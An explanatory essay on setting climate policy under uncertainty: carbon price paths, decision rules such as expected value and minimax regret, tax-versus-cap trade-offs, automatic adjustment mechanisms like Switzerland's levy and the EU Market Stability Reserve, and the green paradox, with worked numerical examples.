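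In most earlier models the best carbon price starts low and rises. In this one it starts high, sometimes rises briefly, and then falls. It falls because early cuts work as insurance, which is worth less once people know more about the danger, and because technology gets cheaper. Making no cuts for the first five years does as much harm as losing 11% of consumption in each of those years, or about $24 trillion in all. For a ten-year delay the equivalent loss is 23% a year, or roughly $100 trillion in all.

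These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions about catastrophe. Its formula implies that a world 3°C warmer has a 25% chance of passing a tipping point in any thirty-year period. Daniel and colleagues call their choice of threshold "at best unduly conservative" and "at worst arbitrary". The cost of delay is more useful for showing how much a serious risk of catastrophe would matter than as an estimate in dollars.

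In *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, van Wijnbergen, van der Ploeg and Olijslagers (2020) argue against a falling carbon price. In their model, climate damage grows with the economy, so the price rises too, and the rise only slows as uncertainty is gradually resolved. The price fell only when they assumed the world could remove enough carbon dioxide to reverse nearly all warming, and then only after 2200. They also argue that governments should encourage cheaper clean technology with a subsidy, not a temporary spike in the carbon price.

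On this point van Wijnbergen and colleagues have the better case, since few governments could plan on carbon removal at that scale. But the two teams disagree mostly about the distant future, and both recommend a substantial initial price. Van Wijnbergen and colleagues' model gives some support to waiting, because when uncertainty shrinks over time, the best price today is lower, and temperatures settle almost half a degree higher.

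More recent work questions whether governments can safely delay cuts. Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2025), in *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate*, included the extra cost of changing quickly, for example because skilled workers are scarce. With a fixed temperature goal, uncertainty then favours earlier investment, and the later the uncertainty is resolved, the stronger this effect. The largest changes are in heavy industry and agriculture, where cuts are expensive. This reverses part of Kolstad's argument. Sunk costs favour waiting if building quickly costs no more than building over thirty years, but Bauer and colleagues assume that it costs more.

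Gasser and colleagues did not model learning, but they argue that it would change little in the near term. Their single policy assumes that nobody ever learns more, and their separate policies assume that everyone learns everything immediately. Real learning lies between the two, and they think it would have to be very fast to affect the 2030 price or the date of net zero. The record on climate sensitivity supports them, but learning about the cost of technology has been much faster, and their study leaves out that uncertainty.

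The people who lose from early action are often not the ones it protects. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek, 2025) models overlapping generations who face random shocks to damage and to the location of a tipping point. In the model, a carbon tax linked to total past emissions lowered average warming from about 3°C to 2.7°C and made extreme damage much less likely. It raised overall welfare by the equivalent of 1.6% of consumption, but the first generations lost up to 5%. When Kübler and colleagues required that no generation lose, the tax had to be much lower and the overall gain fell to 0.42%.

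How much to cut emissions also depends on how well people can insure themselves against a bad climate. In Kübler's 2022 model, many households cannot do this through financial markets. The best level of emissions cuts is then up to three times as high as with perfect insurance, because cutting emissions is one of the few ways left to reduce the risk.

### One decision, worked through

A government faces a threat that may be mild or severe. Acting now costs 30 in either case. Waiting costs nothing if the threat is mild and 100 if it is severe. A partial step costs 10 now and another 55 if the threat is severe. Regret is the cost of a choice minus the cost of the best choice for the outcome that occurred. The figures are not discounted.

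| Choice | Cost if mild | Cost if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Partial step | 10 | 65 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Act now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If *p* is the probability that the threat is severe, the expected costs are:

wait = 100p

partial step = 10 + 55p

act now = 30

Waiting has the lowest expected cost when *p*, the probability of the severe case, is below 22%, the partial step between 22% and 36%, and acting now above 36%. The partial step is like buying an option, because the government pays 10 now to cut a possible later bill from 100 to 55.

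If the severe case has a probability of 30%, the partial step is best, with an expected cost of 26.5. If a study could show which case was true before the government had to choose, the government would act only in the severe case, and the expected cost would fall to 9. The study would therefore be worth up to 17.5, but nothing if its results came after the decision.

A government that wants the smallest possible regret looks only at the last column, so it acts now whether the chance of the severe case is 1% or 90%.

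### Expected value

Minimising expected cost weights every outcome by its probability and gives the lowest average cost over many separate decisions. Its weakness is that someone must estimate the probability. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the severe case at 15% and would wait, while another puts it at 45% and would act now. If the government averages their estimates, it gets 30% and takes the partial step, which neither expert recommends. That may be a sensible hedge if the two are equally credible, but averaging their estimates does not show that they are.

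Climate modellers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They often average the results of many models with equal weights, a practice known as "model democracy". In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio argue that policy analysts should use the whole set of models without weighting them, because nobody has a convincing basis for choosing weights.

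### Catastrophic tails

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 2009 that an expected-value calculation can fail to give a finite answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that warming of 5°C has a 4% chance and does 10 units of harm, and that each further degree is half as likely but twice as harmful. Then 5°C adds 0.4 to expected harm, as does each further degree, so the total grows without limit. If each further degree were still twice as harmful but only a quarter as likely, the additions would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, and the total would never exceed 0.8.

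Weitzman held that climate risk resembles the first case. Scientists have only limited data on how the climate responds to very high concentrations of carbon dioxide, so the probability of warming falls slowly as the warming becomes more extreme (a "fat tail"). In the usual economic formula for welfare, losses also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these assumptions make expected harm infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost anything to reduce the risk. In practice an analyst has to put some limit on the worst loss, and Weitzman argued that this limit may affect the answer more than the discount rate does.

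William Nordhaus, who built DICE, replied that the result needs both assumptions. If the tail is a little thinner, or if the loss of welfare has a limit, expected harm is finite. Societies do not behave as though they would pay any price to avoid a tiny chance of disaster, and by the same reasoning they would have to spend without limit on protection against asteroids. He also noted that governments can change course. In his own model, catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damage rose steeply and governments failed to respond.

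Nordhaus was right that an infinite expected loss is no guide to setting a tax, but Weitzman's practical warning still holds. In Daniel and colleagues' model the expected loss is finite, yet the initial carbon price depends crucially on their assumptions about catastrophe, for which there is hardly any data.

### Smallest maximum regret

Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, does not require probabilities. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, to create 42 possible worlds. They worked out the best policy for each world, added a policy of doing nothing, and calculated the regret of each of the 43 policies in every world.

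DeCanio and colleagues repeated this for nine combinations of abatement cost and damage. Each time, the winning policy was one designed for a discount rate of 2%, and it kept peak warming below 2°C in seven of the nine. They see the rule as a way to build consensus, since it limits how badly a policy can turn out by the standards of people who disagree about both the climate and what they owe to future generations.

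But the choice of a low rate results partly from the way regret is calculated, because low discount rates shrink future losses least and so make mistakes look largest. Under one of the climate models, a policy designed for 7% has a maximum regret about ten times that of a policy designed for 1%. People who believe 7% is correct would not accept that comparison. The study's baseline also makes weak policies look worse than they should, because it follows an extended version of RCP8.5, the scenario with implausible coal use.

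Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used a much wider set of 100 model structures, which combined published assumptions about society, climate, damage and abatement. They found the best policy for each structure and tested every policy in every structure. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached net zero in 2050. Peak warming under that policy ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C, compared with 1.8 to 5°C across all the policies. The policy that maximised average welfare, with the structures weighted equally, reached net zero almost thirty years later.

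In these runs, emitting about 1,800 billion tonnes too much carbon dioxide caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting too little by the same amount. In the worst cases, it caused fifteen times as much.

The thirty-year gap probably overstates the effect of the choice of rule. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy with the smallest average regret, and it too reached net zero in 2050. But with equal weights and the same units, minimising average regret must rank policies the same way as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable result in each world is fixed. In the worked example, at a probability of 30%, each option's expected regret is its expected cost minus 9. Something else must therefore explain much of the gap, possibly the units in which the study measures regret.

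A deeper problem with minimax regret is that adding an option can change the decision even if nobody following the rule would choose that option. Suppose the government in the worked example adds a fourth choice, subsidising coal, which saves 10 if the threat is mild and costs 150 if it is severe. Its largest regret is 120, so the government would not choose it. But the best outcome in the mild case is now a saving of 10, which raises the largest regret of acting now from 30 to 40. The partial step still has a largest regret of 35, so it becomes the best choice under the rule.

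Adding an extreme world can have the same effect. The highest regrets in Rennels and colleagues' study come from worlds where warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect that recent studies of the United States increasingly find to be temporary. An analyst using expected value could give those worlds less weight, but minimax regret gives them full weight as long as they are included. Rennels and colleagues also acknowledge having few alternative models of abatement cost, so their worlds cover more possibilities for damage than for abatement cost.

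### Policies that do acceptably across many futures

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for cases where experts cannot agree on probabilities. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. Analysts start with a few proposed policies and test each against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for conditions that the failures have in common, such as high growth combined with expensive clean energy, and revise the policy to handle them.

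This can narrow a disagreement. In the worked example, experts who put the chance of the severe case anywhere between 40% and 90% would all act now, so they don't need to agree on a figure. Experts need to resolve their differences only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 22% or 36%.

It is difficult to decide what counts as acceptable. If the government can tolerate a cost of up to 70, both the partial step and acting now are acceptable in either case, but if it can tolerate only 60, the partial step fails. Analysts also have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which amounts to a rough judgement of probability. Robust decision making at least makes these choices visible to the people who must live with them, and it is probably most useful for finding a policy's weak points before a government adopts it. It is less useful for choosing between a carbon tax of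 $50 and one of $80, when both may do acceptably in most futures.

### Single numbers in official analysis

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for firm predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. He often cites the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate, given without a range, that health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Leaving out uncertainty is widespread. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) found that British official statistics rarely showed uncertainty and did not show it prominently, despite the Bank of England's good example. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020), Manski complained that researchers had acknowledged the pandemic's uncertainties in words but seldom measured them.

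In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026), he makes a similar complaint about two American climate reports from 2025. The National Academies' report described the harm from emissions almost entirely in words and left out the cost of cutting them. A rival report, which the Department of Energy commissioned from five authors known for disputing mainstream climate science, stressed the cost of cuts and played down the harm. An official could not use either report to decide how strict a rule should be. The comparison is a little unfair to the Academies, because their committee had to answer a yes-or-no question about whether emissions endanger the public.

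The Energy Department's report contained the beginnings of a proper analysis. It stated that no controls are economically justified if climate sensitivity is below 2°C, that immediate, aggressive controls become more imperative if it is above 4.5°C, and that policy must take account of the uncertainty. But it then argued against regulating vehicle emissions without estimating how likely either case was. The IPCC's 90% range of 2 to 5°C excludes the values at which no controls would be justified, but includes some of those at which aggressive controls become more imperative.

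Official guidance calls for more than either report provided. The White House budget office sets the rules for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the 2023 version and bring back the 2003 one, which requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for any rule with effects above $1 billion a year. It also covers option value. If delay would bring better information and some costs are irreversible, agencies can count the lost chance to wait as a cost of acting now, but they must also examine the harm that delay could do.

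Jeffrey Clark's 2025 memorandum against pricing emissions makes it hard to strike that balance for climate rules. An analyst who follows both documents can count the money a company would sink into new equipment, but usually can't put a dollar value on the damage from the carbon that builds up while the government waits.

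## Building later correction into the policy

Any forecast a government uses to choose its first step will be wrong to some degree. If the forecast misjudges the cost of cutting emissions, a tax will lead to a different amount of emissions than expected, and a cap will lead to a different carbon price.

### Prices against quantities

Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 which of these errors does less harm. Suppose officials expect the cost of cutting one more tonne to start at zero and rise by $2 with every million tonnes cut. At a cut of 20 million tonnes, each additional tonne emitted does $40 of damage, so officials aim for 20 million, using either a tax of $40 per tonne or a cap. Each tonne then costs $20 more to cut than they expected. Firms facing the tax stop at 10 million tonnes, where cutting another tonne costs $40, while firms under the cap must still cut 20 million, and the last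 tonne costs $60.

The best cut lies between 10 and 20 million tonnes. Its exact position depends on how quickly marginal damage, the damage from one more tonne, falls as firms cut more:

| Fall in marginal damage per million tonnes cut | Best cut (million tonnes) | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 12 | $5 million | $80 million |
| $2 | 15 | $50 million | $50 million |
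| $8 | 18 | $320 million | $20 million |

Each loss is half the distance from the best cut, multiplied by the gap between marginal cost and marginal damage at the cut firms actually make. Weitzman's general result is:

advantage of the tax = variance of the cost error × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

Here c is the slope of marginal cost and b the slope of marginal damage. The tax does better than the cap when marginal damage is flatter than marginal cost, and worse when it is steeper. Mistakes about damage don't affect this comparison unless they tend to coincide with mistakes about cost. Firms respond to their own costs and to the policy, so a mistake about damage alone would make a tax and a cap miss the best level of emissions by the same amount.

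Because carbon dioxide accumulates, marginal damage, the harm from one more tonne, barely depends on how much the world emits in any one year. The world emits 38 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 0.017°C of warming. If damage rises with the square of warming and the world is already 2°C warmer, stopping all emissions for a year would lower the damage from the next tonne by less than 1%. Harris and Pizer (2020), in *Using Taxes to Meet an Emission Target*, cite this nearly constant marginal damage as the usual economic reason for preferring a carbon tax.

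The argument for choosing a tax because carbon accumulates is weaker over several decades. A tax that is too low allows extra emissions every year, and the total can grow large enough to change marginal damage, especially near a tipping point. A government that relies on this argument therefore also has a reason to correct the tax before many years of errors add up.

Expected revisions further complicate the choice between a tax and permits. A tax stays the same until the legislature changes it, but a permit price moves as soon as traders expect a change. Harris and Pizer note that the price movement helps when traders are reacting to real news about costs or damage, and does harm when they are not.

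### How far emissions can miss under a tax

*Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)*, from Resources for the Future and Environmental Defense Fund, estimates how much US emissions could vary under the same carbon tax. It models a tax that starts at $40 a tonne in 2020 and rises 3% a year above inflation, to about $62 in 2035. Energy-related emissions in 2035 then have a 95% chance of being between 2.8 and 4.4 billion tonnes, with the top of the range 57% above the bottom.

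The range comes from uncertainty about economic growth, the relative cost of fossil fuels and clean technology, and how strongly firms and households respond to a carbon price. The brief emphasizes the last of these. In a comparison of 11 models, a $25 tax rising 5% a year cut emissions by between 13% and 35% over its first decade.

Chen, Goulder and Hafstead (2018), in *The Sensitivity of CO2 Emissions under a Carbon Tax*, seem to disagree. They found that different forecasts of growth, fuel prices or energy efficiency greatly change baseline emissions but have little effect on the cut a tax achieves. But they varied the baseline within a single model, so they could not capture how much models differ in predicting people's response to a tax. Errors in the baseline and in the predicted response are probably both large.

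### Price floors and ceilings

A government running a trading system can limit the price of allowances by refusing to auction them below a floor and selling extra ones at a ceiling. In the example above, a $50 ceiling would let firms cut emissions by 15 million tonnes and buy allowances for the other 5 million. If marginal damage falls by only $0.50 for each million tonnes cut, adding the ceiling reduces the loss under the cap from $80 million to about $11 million. If it falls by $8, the ceiling raises the loss from $20 million to $45 million, because the extra emissions do more harm than the firms save.

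California and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, both set a floor price for allowances and keep a reserve of extra allowances to sell if the price rises to a set trigger. In May 2016 California sold only about a tenth of the allowances it offered, at the floor price, and held back the rest. In the regional market, power companies bought the whole reserve in 2014, at a trigger price of just $4 a ton, and again in 2015, at $6.

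A limited reserve of allowances sets only a soft ceiling on the carbon price, because the price can keep rising once the reserve runs out. The EU has chosen this kind of ceiling for its planned second carbon market, which covers fuel for road transport and buildings. Under a deal described in The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*, officials can release 40 million extra allowances, up from 20 million, when the price passes €45 in 2020 prices.

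A hard price ceiling with unlimited allowance sales gives up certainty about emissions. But Hafstead, Metcalf and Williams, in *Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax through a Tax Adjustment Mechanism*, call the certainty of an ordinary cap "somewhat illusory" because Congress would loosen it if prices became unacceptable. With a ceiling in the law, firms at least know in advance the price at which the emissions limit will loosen.

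### Tax increases triggered by emissions

In 2009, Gilbert Metcalf proposed a carbon tax that adjusts to meet an emissions target. The law would set a starting rate, a normal growth rate and a series of benchmarks for total emissions. If emissions exceeded a benchmark, the tax would grow faster until they were back in line with the benchmarks.

Hafstead and colleagues discuss whether the legislature should use annual or cumulative emissions as the benchmark, and how long the rule should run. Annual emissions are easy to understand, but a cold winter or a recession can push them past a benchmark. Cumulative emissions are steadier and closer to what causes the damage. The rule should run for at least ten to fifteen years, to overlap with the country's international emissions commitments, and longer-lived investments call for a longer period. But they doubt that anyone can set credible targets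 more than 35 to 40 years ahead.

Resources for the Future and Environmental Defense Fund tested such designs in a model. Small, frequent increases met targets more cheaply than large, rare ones. Benchmarks taken from modelled projections also worked better than a straight line to the final target, which in some cases raised costs without making emissions more certain. The rule therefore depends on a forecast too, and a poor forecast will trigger increases at the wrong time.

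A 2018 bill, the MARKET CHOICE Act, would have added $2 to the tax every two years while cumulative emissions were above target. In the model, this raised the chance of meeting the target from 54% to 72%, at an extra cost of about $1 for each tonne cut. But average emissions fell by only 1% and the worst plausible outcome by only 3%, so many of the added successes must have been cases that would otherwise have narrowly missed the target. The brief concludes that the initial tax path matters most.

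Harris and Pizer reach a similar result in dollars. On one reading of their model, a simple carbon tax is worth $34 billion a year more than no policy, and a trading system with a price floor and ceiling adds another $3 billion. Simple rules for adjusting the tax capture between 37% and 96% of the extra gain, depending on the rule and on how one values meeting the target. Harris and Pizer question whether a legislature would accept some of the better rules, which change the price suddenly by 30% or more. They also point out that a tax rule can only react to past emissions, while a permit price already reflects what traders expect.

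### Switzerland's carbon levy

Switzerland applied such a rule to its emissions from 2008 to 2020, through a levy on heating and other thermal fuels. The levy began at 12 francs a tonne in 2008. By 2012 it had reached 36 francs, and the law let the government raise it to as much as 120 francs if emissions missed interim targets. droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012) reproduces the thresholds, and BAFU's *Emissionen von Treibhausgasen nach CO2-Gesetz und Übereinkommen von Paris* (2026), from the Swiss environment office, gives the latest emissions figures. Both are percentages of 1990 emissions:

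| Year measured | Thresholds and the levy each triggers | Emissions, corrected for weather | New levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | above 79%: 60 francs | 82.6% | 60 francs from 2014 |
| 2014 | above 76%: 72 francs; above 78%: 84 francs | 79.0% | 84 francs from 2016 |
| 2016 | above 73%: 96 francs; above 76%: 120 francs | 75.5% | 96 francs from 2018 |
| 2020 | above 67%: 120 francs | 69.5% | 120 francs from 2022 |

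The government always applied the rule, but emissions missed the threshold every time. This fits the American finding that later increases rarely make up for a starting price that is too low. Each increase came more than a year after the year in which emissions missed the threshold.

The correction for weather decided two of these four increases. The winter months of 2014 were mild, and uncorrected emissions were only 69% of their 1990 level, low enough to avoid any increase. In 2020 they were about 61%, again below the threshold. The correction was sensible, since a warm winter lowers emissions without making heating more efficient, but it meant that a technical formula determined the tax. Because the levy rose in fixed steps, small differences in emissions also had large effects. On the latest figures, a difference of half a percentage point in 2016, or about 120,000 tonnes, decided whether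 the levy was 96 francs or 120.

The levy has reached its maximum, and the law provides for no further increase. In 2017 Hafstead and colleagues doubted that a rule ending in 2020 would encourage many cuts afterwards. Emissions nevertheless fell to 56.7% of their 1990 level by 2024. This is weak evidence against their view, because fuel prices jumped in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the levy's last increase took effect that year.

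### The EU's Market Stability Reserve

The EU adjusts the supply of allowances in its main trading system without setting a price. According to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits* (2026), the EU created the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019, because a surplus had built up after the 2008 financial crisis. Each year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation, meaning those issued but not yet used. If the count exceeds 833 million, it moves allowances from later auctions into the reserve, taking 24% of the total or the excess over 833 million, whichever is smaller. If the count falls below 400 million, it releases allowances from the reserve.

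The EU carbon market had a surplus of 1,023 million allowances at the end of 2025. The Commission is withholding 190 million allowances from auction over the twelve months from September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* reports. That is the surplus's excess over 833 million, which the Commission used because it was smaller than roughly a quarter of the surplus, 246 million.

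The definition of the surplus matters as much as the threshold. In July the Commission proposed subtracting 173 million allowances from the count to reflect past demand from airlines, according to Öko-Institut. The change would apply from 2028. If it had applied in 2026, the Commission would have withheld fewer than 20 million allowances.

Regulators also can't tell from the size of a surplus alone why firms are holding spare allowances. Output may have fallen, leaving firms with allowances they don't need, in which case withholding some corrects an error in the forecast behind the cap. Or firms may be saving allowances because they expect scarcity later, in which case the reserve tightens supply further even though firms have already prepared for that scarcity.

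The EU also cancels allowances when the reserve holds more than a set number, which permanently lowers total emissions. It had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024. Sandbag (2026), a climate research group, reports that the EU cancelled another 270 million on 1 January 2026, leaving 400 million in the reserve.

On 1 April 2026, when energy prices were high, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve. Governments and the European Parliament agreed on 20 October to keep cancellation but raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). The change could preserve up to 300 million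 allowances, equal to about a quarter of the system's 2025 emissions. Lawmakers want them available in case supply runs short in the late 2030s and early 2040s, when the cap will be very low.

The Commission's July proposal would also halve the intake rate to 12% from 2028. According to ICAP, the upper threshold would fall by 4% a year from 2029. A shrinking threshold makes sense because a surplus that is normal in a large market is excessive in a small one. But although the reserve runs automatically from year to year, politicians have rewritten its rules about every three or four years. The EU adopted it in 2015 with a 12% intake rate, doubled the rate and added cancellation in 2018, extended the higher rate in 2023, and is now revising both the rate and cancellation.

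### Scheduled reviews

Legislators can also set the date of a correction without deciding its content in advance. Joseph Aldy, an economist at Harvard, has proposed that the US president periodically recommend a new carbon tax rate, which Congress would accept or reject without amendment. This would let officials use evidence that was not built into a formula, such as a new estimate of climate damage.

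A review also gives opponents a date to organise around. In 2011 the British government set its fourth carbon budget, covering 2023 to 2027, and ministers who thought it too strict secured a review for 2014. The government then left the budget unchanged, but firms had spent three years unsure whether the limit would survive.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Flood planners have developed a method between an automatic formula and an open review. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan assumes the sea will rise about 90 centimetres by 2100 but includes steps for a much larger rise. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of flood walls and how often it closes the Thames Barrier. It brings decisions forward or delays them as the indicators change.

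Each decision has to come early enough to leave time for construction. Suppose a new barrier must be ready when the sea has risen 60 centimetres, and takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, work must begin at 42 centimetres. If it rises 10 millimetres a year, work must begin at 30 centimetres. The planners still need a forecast, but only for the next 30 years rather than the whole century.

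In the winter of 2013–14 the agency closed the barrier 50 times, 41 of them to protect against river flooding. It regards about 50 closures a year as the most the barrier can reliably sustain. In 2023 it moved the date for raising the upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050. Higher defences should reduce the need for closures. The agency now plans to choose a long-term replacement for the barrier by 2040 and have it working by 2070.

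The method has therefore changed real deadlines, but it is still untested in the hardest case, when an indicator shows that a project costing billions is needed and ministers want to spend the money on other things. It also suits sea walls better than carbon taxes, because a tide gauge measures the threat directly and London's flood policy doesn't affect the reading. Emissions under a carbon tax depend on the economy and the weather as well as the tax.

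### Pension ages and life expectancy

Pension planners face a similar problem, because people may live longer than the government forecast when it set the pension age. Several European countries have linked the pension age to life expectancy by law. Denmark did so in 2006, aiming for people to draw a pension for an average of about 14.5 years. Its parliament votes every five years on the increase that the formula implies, and each increase takes effect 15 years later. In May 2025 it voted to raise the age to 70, starting in 2040. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had already said that her party no longer wanted the increases to be automatic.

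Other governments have changed the link itself. The Netherlands originally raised the pension age by a year for every extra year of life expectancy. In 2019 it froze the age for two years and reduced later increases to eight months for each extra year. Slovakia introduced a link in 2017, replaced it with a maximum age of 64 in 2019, and restored it in 2022.

Britain relies on reviews of the state pension age, which the law requires at least every six years. In 2017 the government accepted a recommendation to raise the age to 68 between 2037 and 2039, seven years earlier than planned. After the next review, in 2023, it postponed the decision, partly because projections of life expectancy had fallen. As a result, people then around fifty still did not know when they could claim their state pension.

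Life expectancy is well suited to an automatic rule because it changes slowly, statisticians measure it every year, and hardly anyone disputes the figures. Even so, two of these three countries weakened their link within a decade. Denmark may have done better because it gives 15 years' notice, so the politicians who vote for an increase impose it on people still far from retirement.

### Revising and committing

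Firms decide whether to invest based on the carbon price they expect, which may be lower than the one the government promises. Suppose a cleaner plant pays for itself at €100 a tonne, and the law sets a future price of €120. If the firm sees a 40% chance that a later government will freeze the price at €60, it expects an average of €96 and does not build. The later government has a reason to freeze the price, because once firms have built their clean plants, a lower price pleases voters without undoing the investment.

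A government with discretion over a carbon price may change it for reasons other than new evidence about emissions or climate damage, as Germany did with its price on heating and motor fuels. The law set a price for each year from 2021 to 2025. In 2022, when gas prices soared, the government cancelled the increase due in 2023. At the end of 2023, after a court ruling left its budget short of money, it restored the €45 price originally set for 2024.

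A 2026 bill from the Bundesumweltministerium, Germany's environment ministry, would respond to a one-year delay to the EU's second carbon market by keeping the German carbon price between €55 and €65 in 2027. *Eingefrorener CO₂-Preis 2027* (2026), by FÖS, a German think tank that campaigns for environmental taxes, estimates that this would leave the government's climate fund €4 billion short. In its comments on the bill, FÖS (2026) also objects that the bill shows households and firms that politicians can change the price path at short notice. The criticism is fair, although the price had already changed at short notice twice.

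Fixed rules can work badly when conditions change. If the Market Stability Reserve kept its threshold of 833 million allowances while the cap fell towards zero, the surplus could eventually exceed a year's emissions without triggering any withdrawal. A rule that can only raise a carbon tax would keep raising it after recovery from a recession pushed emissions above the benchmark, even if cheap clean technology was about to bring them down. Letting the tax fall too would reduce this risk, but Resources for the Future and Environmental Defense Fund found that it can also lower the chance of meeting the emissions target.

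Hafstead and colleagues consider handing the decision to an independent agency, as governments do with interest rates. That would keep some flexibility and reduce lobbyists' influence. But they doubt that Congress would give up control of a tax, and the US Constitution might not allow it.

A policy can combine the two approaches. A rule works best for small corrections, made within limits that firms can plan for and based on a measurement that is hard to dispute. Scheduled reviews are better for changing the target, the benchmarks or the rule itself, and these changes damage trust less if they take effect several years after the review.

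Switzerland's carbon levy shows why automatic adjustment is useful. In June 2021 voters rejected a climate law that aimed to halve emissions by 2030. According to Enerdata, the levy still rose by 25% the following January because emissions in 2020 had missed a threshold already in force. The government would have struggled to get new approval for that increase. However, the rule could not raise the levy above 120 francs, and changing that limit would require the kind of political decision that voters had just rejected.

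## How firms react before a policy takes effect

A carbon price can change emissions years before anyone pays it, because firms act on the policies they expect. A company that owns oil or coal may hurry to sell it while the price is still good, which raises emissions in the meantime. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn named this effect the green paradox in 2008. But a company planning a coal-fired power station may drop the plan, which lowers emissions before the policy starts.

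### Why fuel owners might sell sooner

An oil owner can sell a barrel today or leave it in the ground to sell later. Suppose the barrel costs almost nothing to extract and sells for $60 now, and the owner expects a price of $98 in ten years. At 5% interest, the two sales are worth about the same today. If the owner then learns of a climate law that will lower the later price by $20, the later sale is worth only $48 in today's money, so the owner does better to sell now. Other owners reason the same way, and their extra oil lowers today's price until selling now and selling later are again worth the same. The lower price encourages people to burn more oil before the law takes effect.

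Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, illustrate the theory with a law that, from 2050, caps oil use at 83% below its starting level. In their example, owners eventually sell every barrel, so they sell the oil blocked by the cap either before 2050 or in the next century. Their figures imply that oil use rises by about a fifth as soon as the law passes, and that the law doesn't reduce the total amount of oil eventually used.

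That is an extreme case, because it assumes that oil costs nothing to extract and that output can rise overnight. If each further tonne costs more to extract than the last, a future carbon price also leaves the most expensive fuel in the ground. Emissions still rise before the policy starts, but total emissions fall. This version suits coal better, which the world is in no danger of running out of. Proved coal reserves in 2012 would have lasted 112 years at that year's rate of production, compared with 54 years for oil, according to an early version of *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2013).

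### Why investors might hold back

A power station takes decades to earn back its cost. Suppose a coal plant costs $1 billion and earns $70 million a year after running costs. At 6% interest, 40 years of those earnings are worth about $1.05 billion today, so the plant is just worth building. If investors expect a carbon price to close the plant after 20 years, they will value its earnings at only about $800 million and won't build it. They would be avoiding a stranded asset, which is a plant that loses its value before the end of its planned life.

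The same expectation affects an existing plant much less. Its owner can't get the $1 billion back, so they will keep running the plant as long as its revenue covers its operating costs.

Which reaction is larger therefore depends a great deal on how much new equipment it takes to extract and burn the fuel. An owner with spare capacity can sell more next month, but one who must first drill wells that pay off over twenty years has a reason to drill fewer.

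### The Waxman-Markey bill

The best-studied case is a US bill that never became law. In 2009, US Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey proposed a national emissions trading system that would have cut covered emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009. The Senate worked on a similar one, but Lindsey Graham, its leading Republican supporter, withdrew his support in April 2010, and the Senate gave up that July.

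Researchers can follow the bill's prospects day by day because people bet on them. Traders on a website called Intrade could buy a contract that paid a dollar if a US cap-and-trade law passed by the end of 2010. The contract's price peaked at 57 cents when the House voted, which implies a 57% chance of passage.

Norman and Schlenker compared daily changes in these odds with changes in the price of oil futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a fixed price up to two years later, after allowing for movements in the stock market. Going from no chance of a law to certainty lowered oil futures prices by 3.4% when they used every day, and by 7.1% when they used only the 26 days on which the odds moved by at least five points. Copper and aluminium prices usually respond to the stock market much as oil prices do, but they showed no significant reaction to the odds. This suggests that oil futures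 probably did not fall only because traders expected the law to slow the economy.

Norman and Schlenker assume that people use 0.6% more oil when its price falls by 1%. The two price estimates then imply that the law would have raised world oil use by 2% to 4%. An earlier version of their paper gave that range, while the December 2024 version gives 2%. Even 2% may be too high for the first year or two, because the 0.6% is a long-run response that includes changes such as buying a larger car. With the short-run figure of 0.26% that they use elsewhere in the paper, the increase would be 0.9% to 1.8%.

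The oil price could also have fallen because traders expected businesses and households to buy fewer machines that burn oil, so a lower price doesn't prove that producers planned to pump faster. Norman and Schlenker point out that US oil stocks fell along with prices, whereas weak demand normally raises stocks, which is good evidence against a drop in current demand. But traders who expected weaker demand later would also have had less reason to store oil, so the falling stocks fit both explanations.

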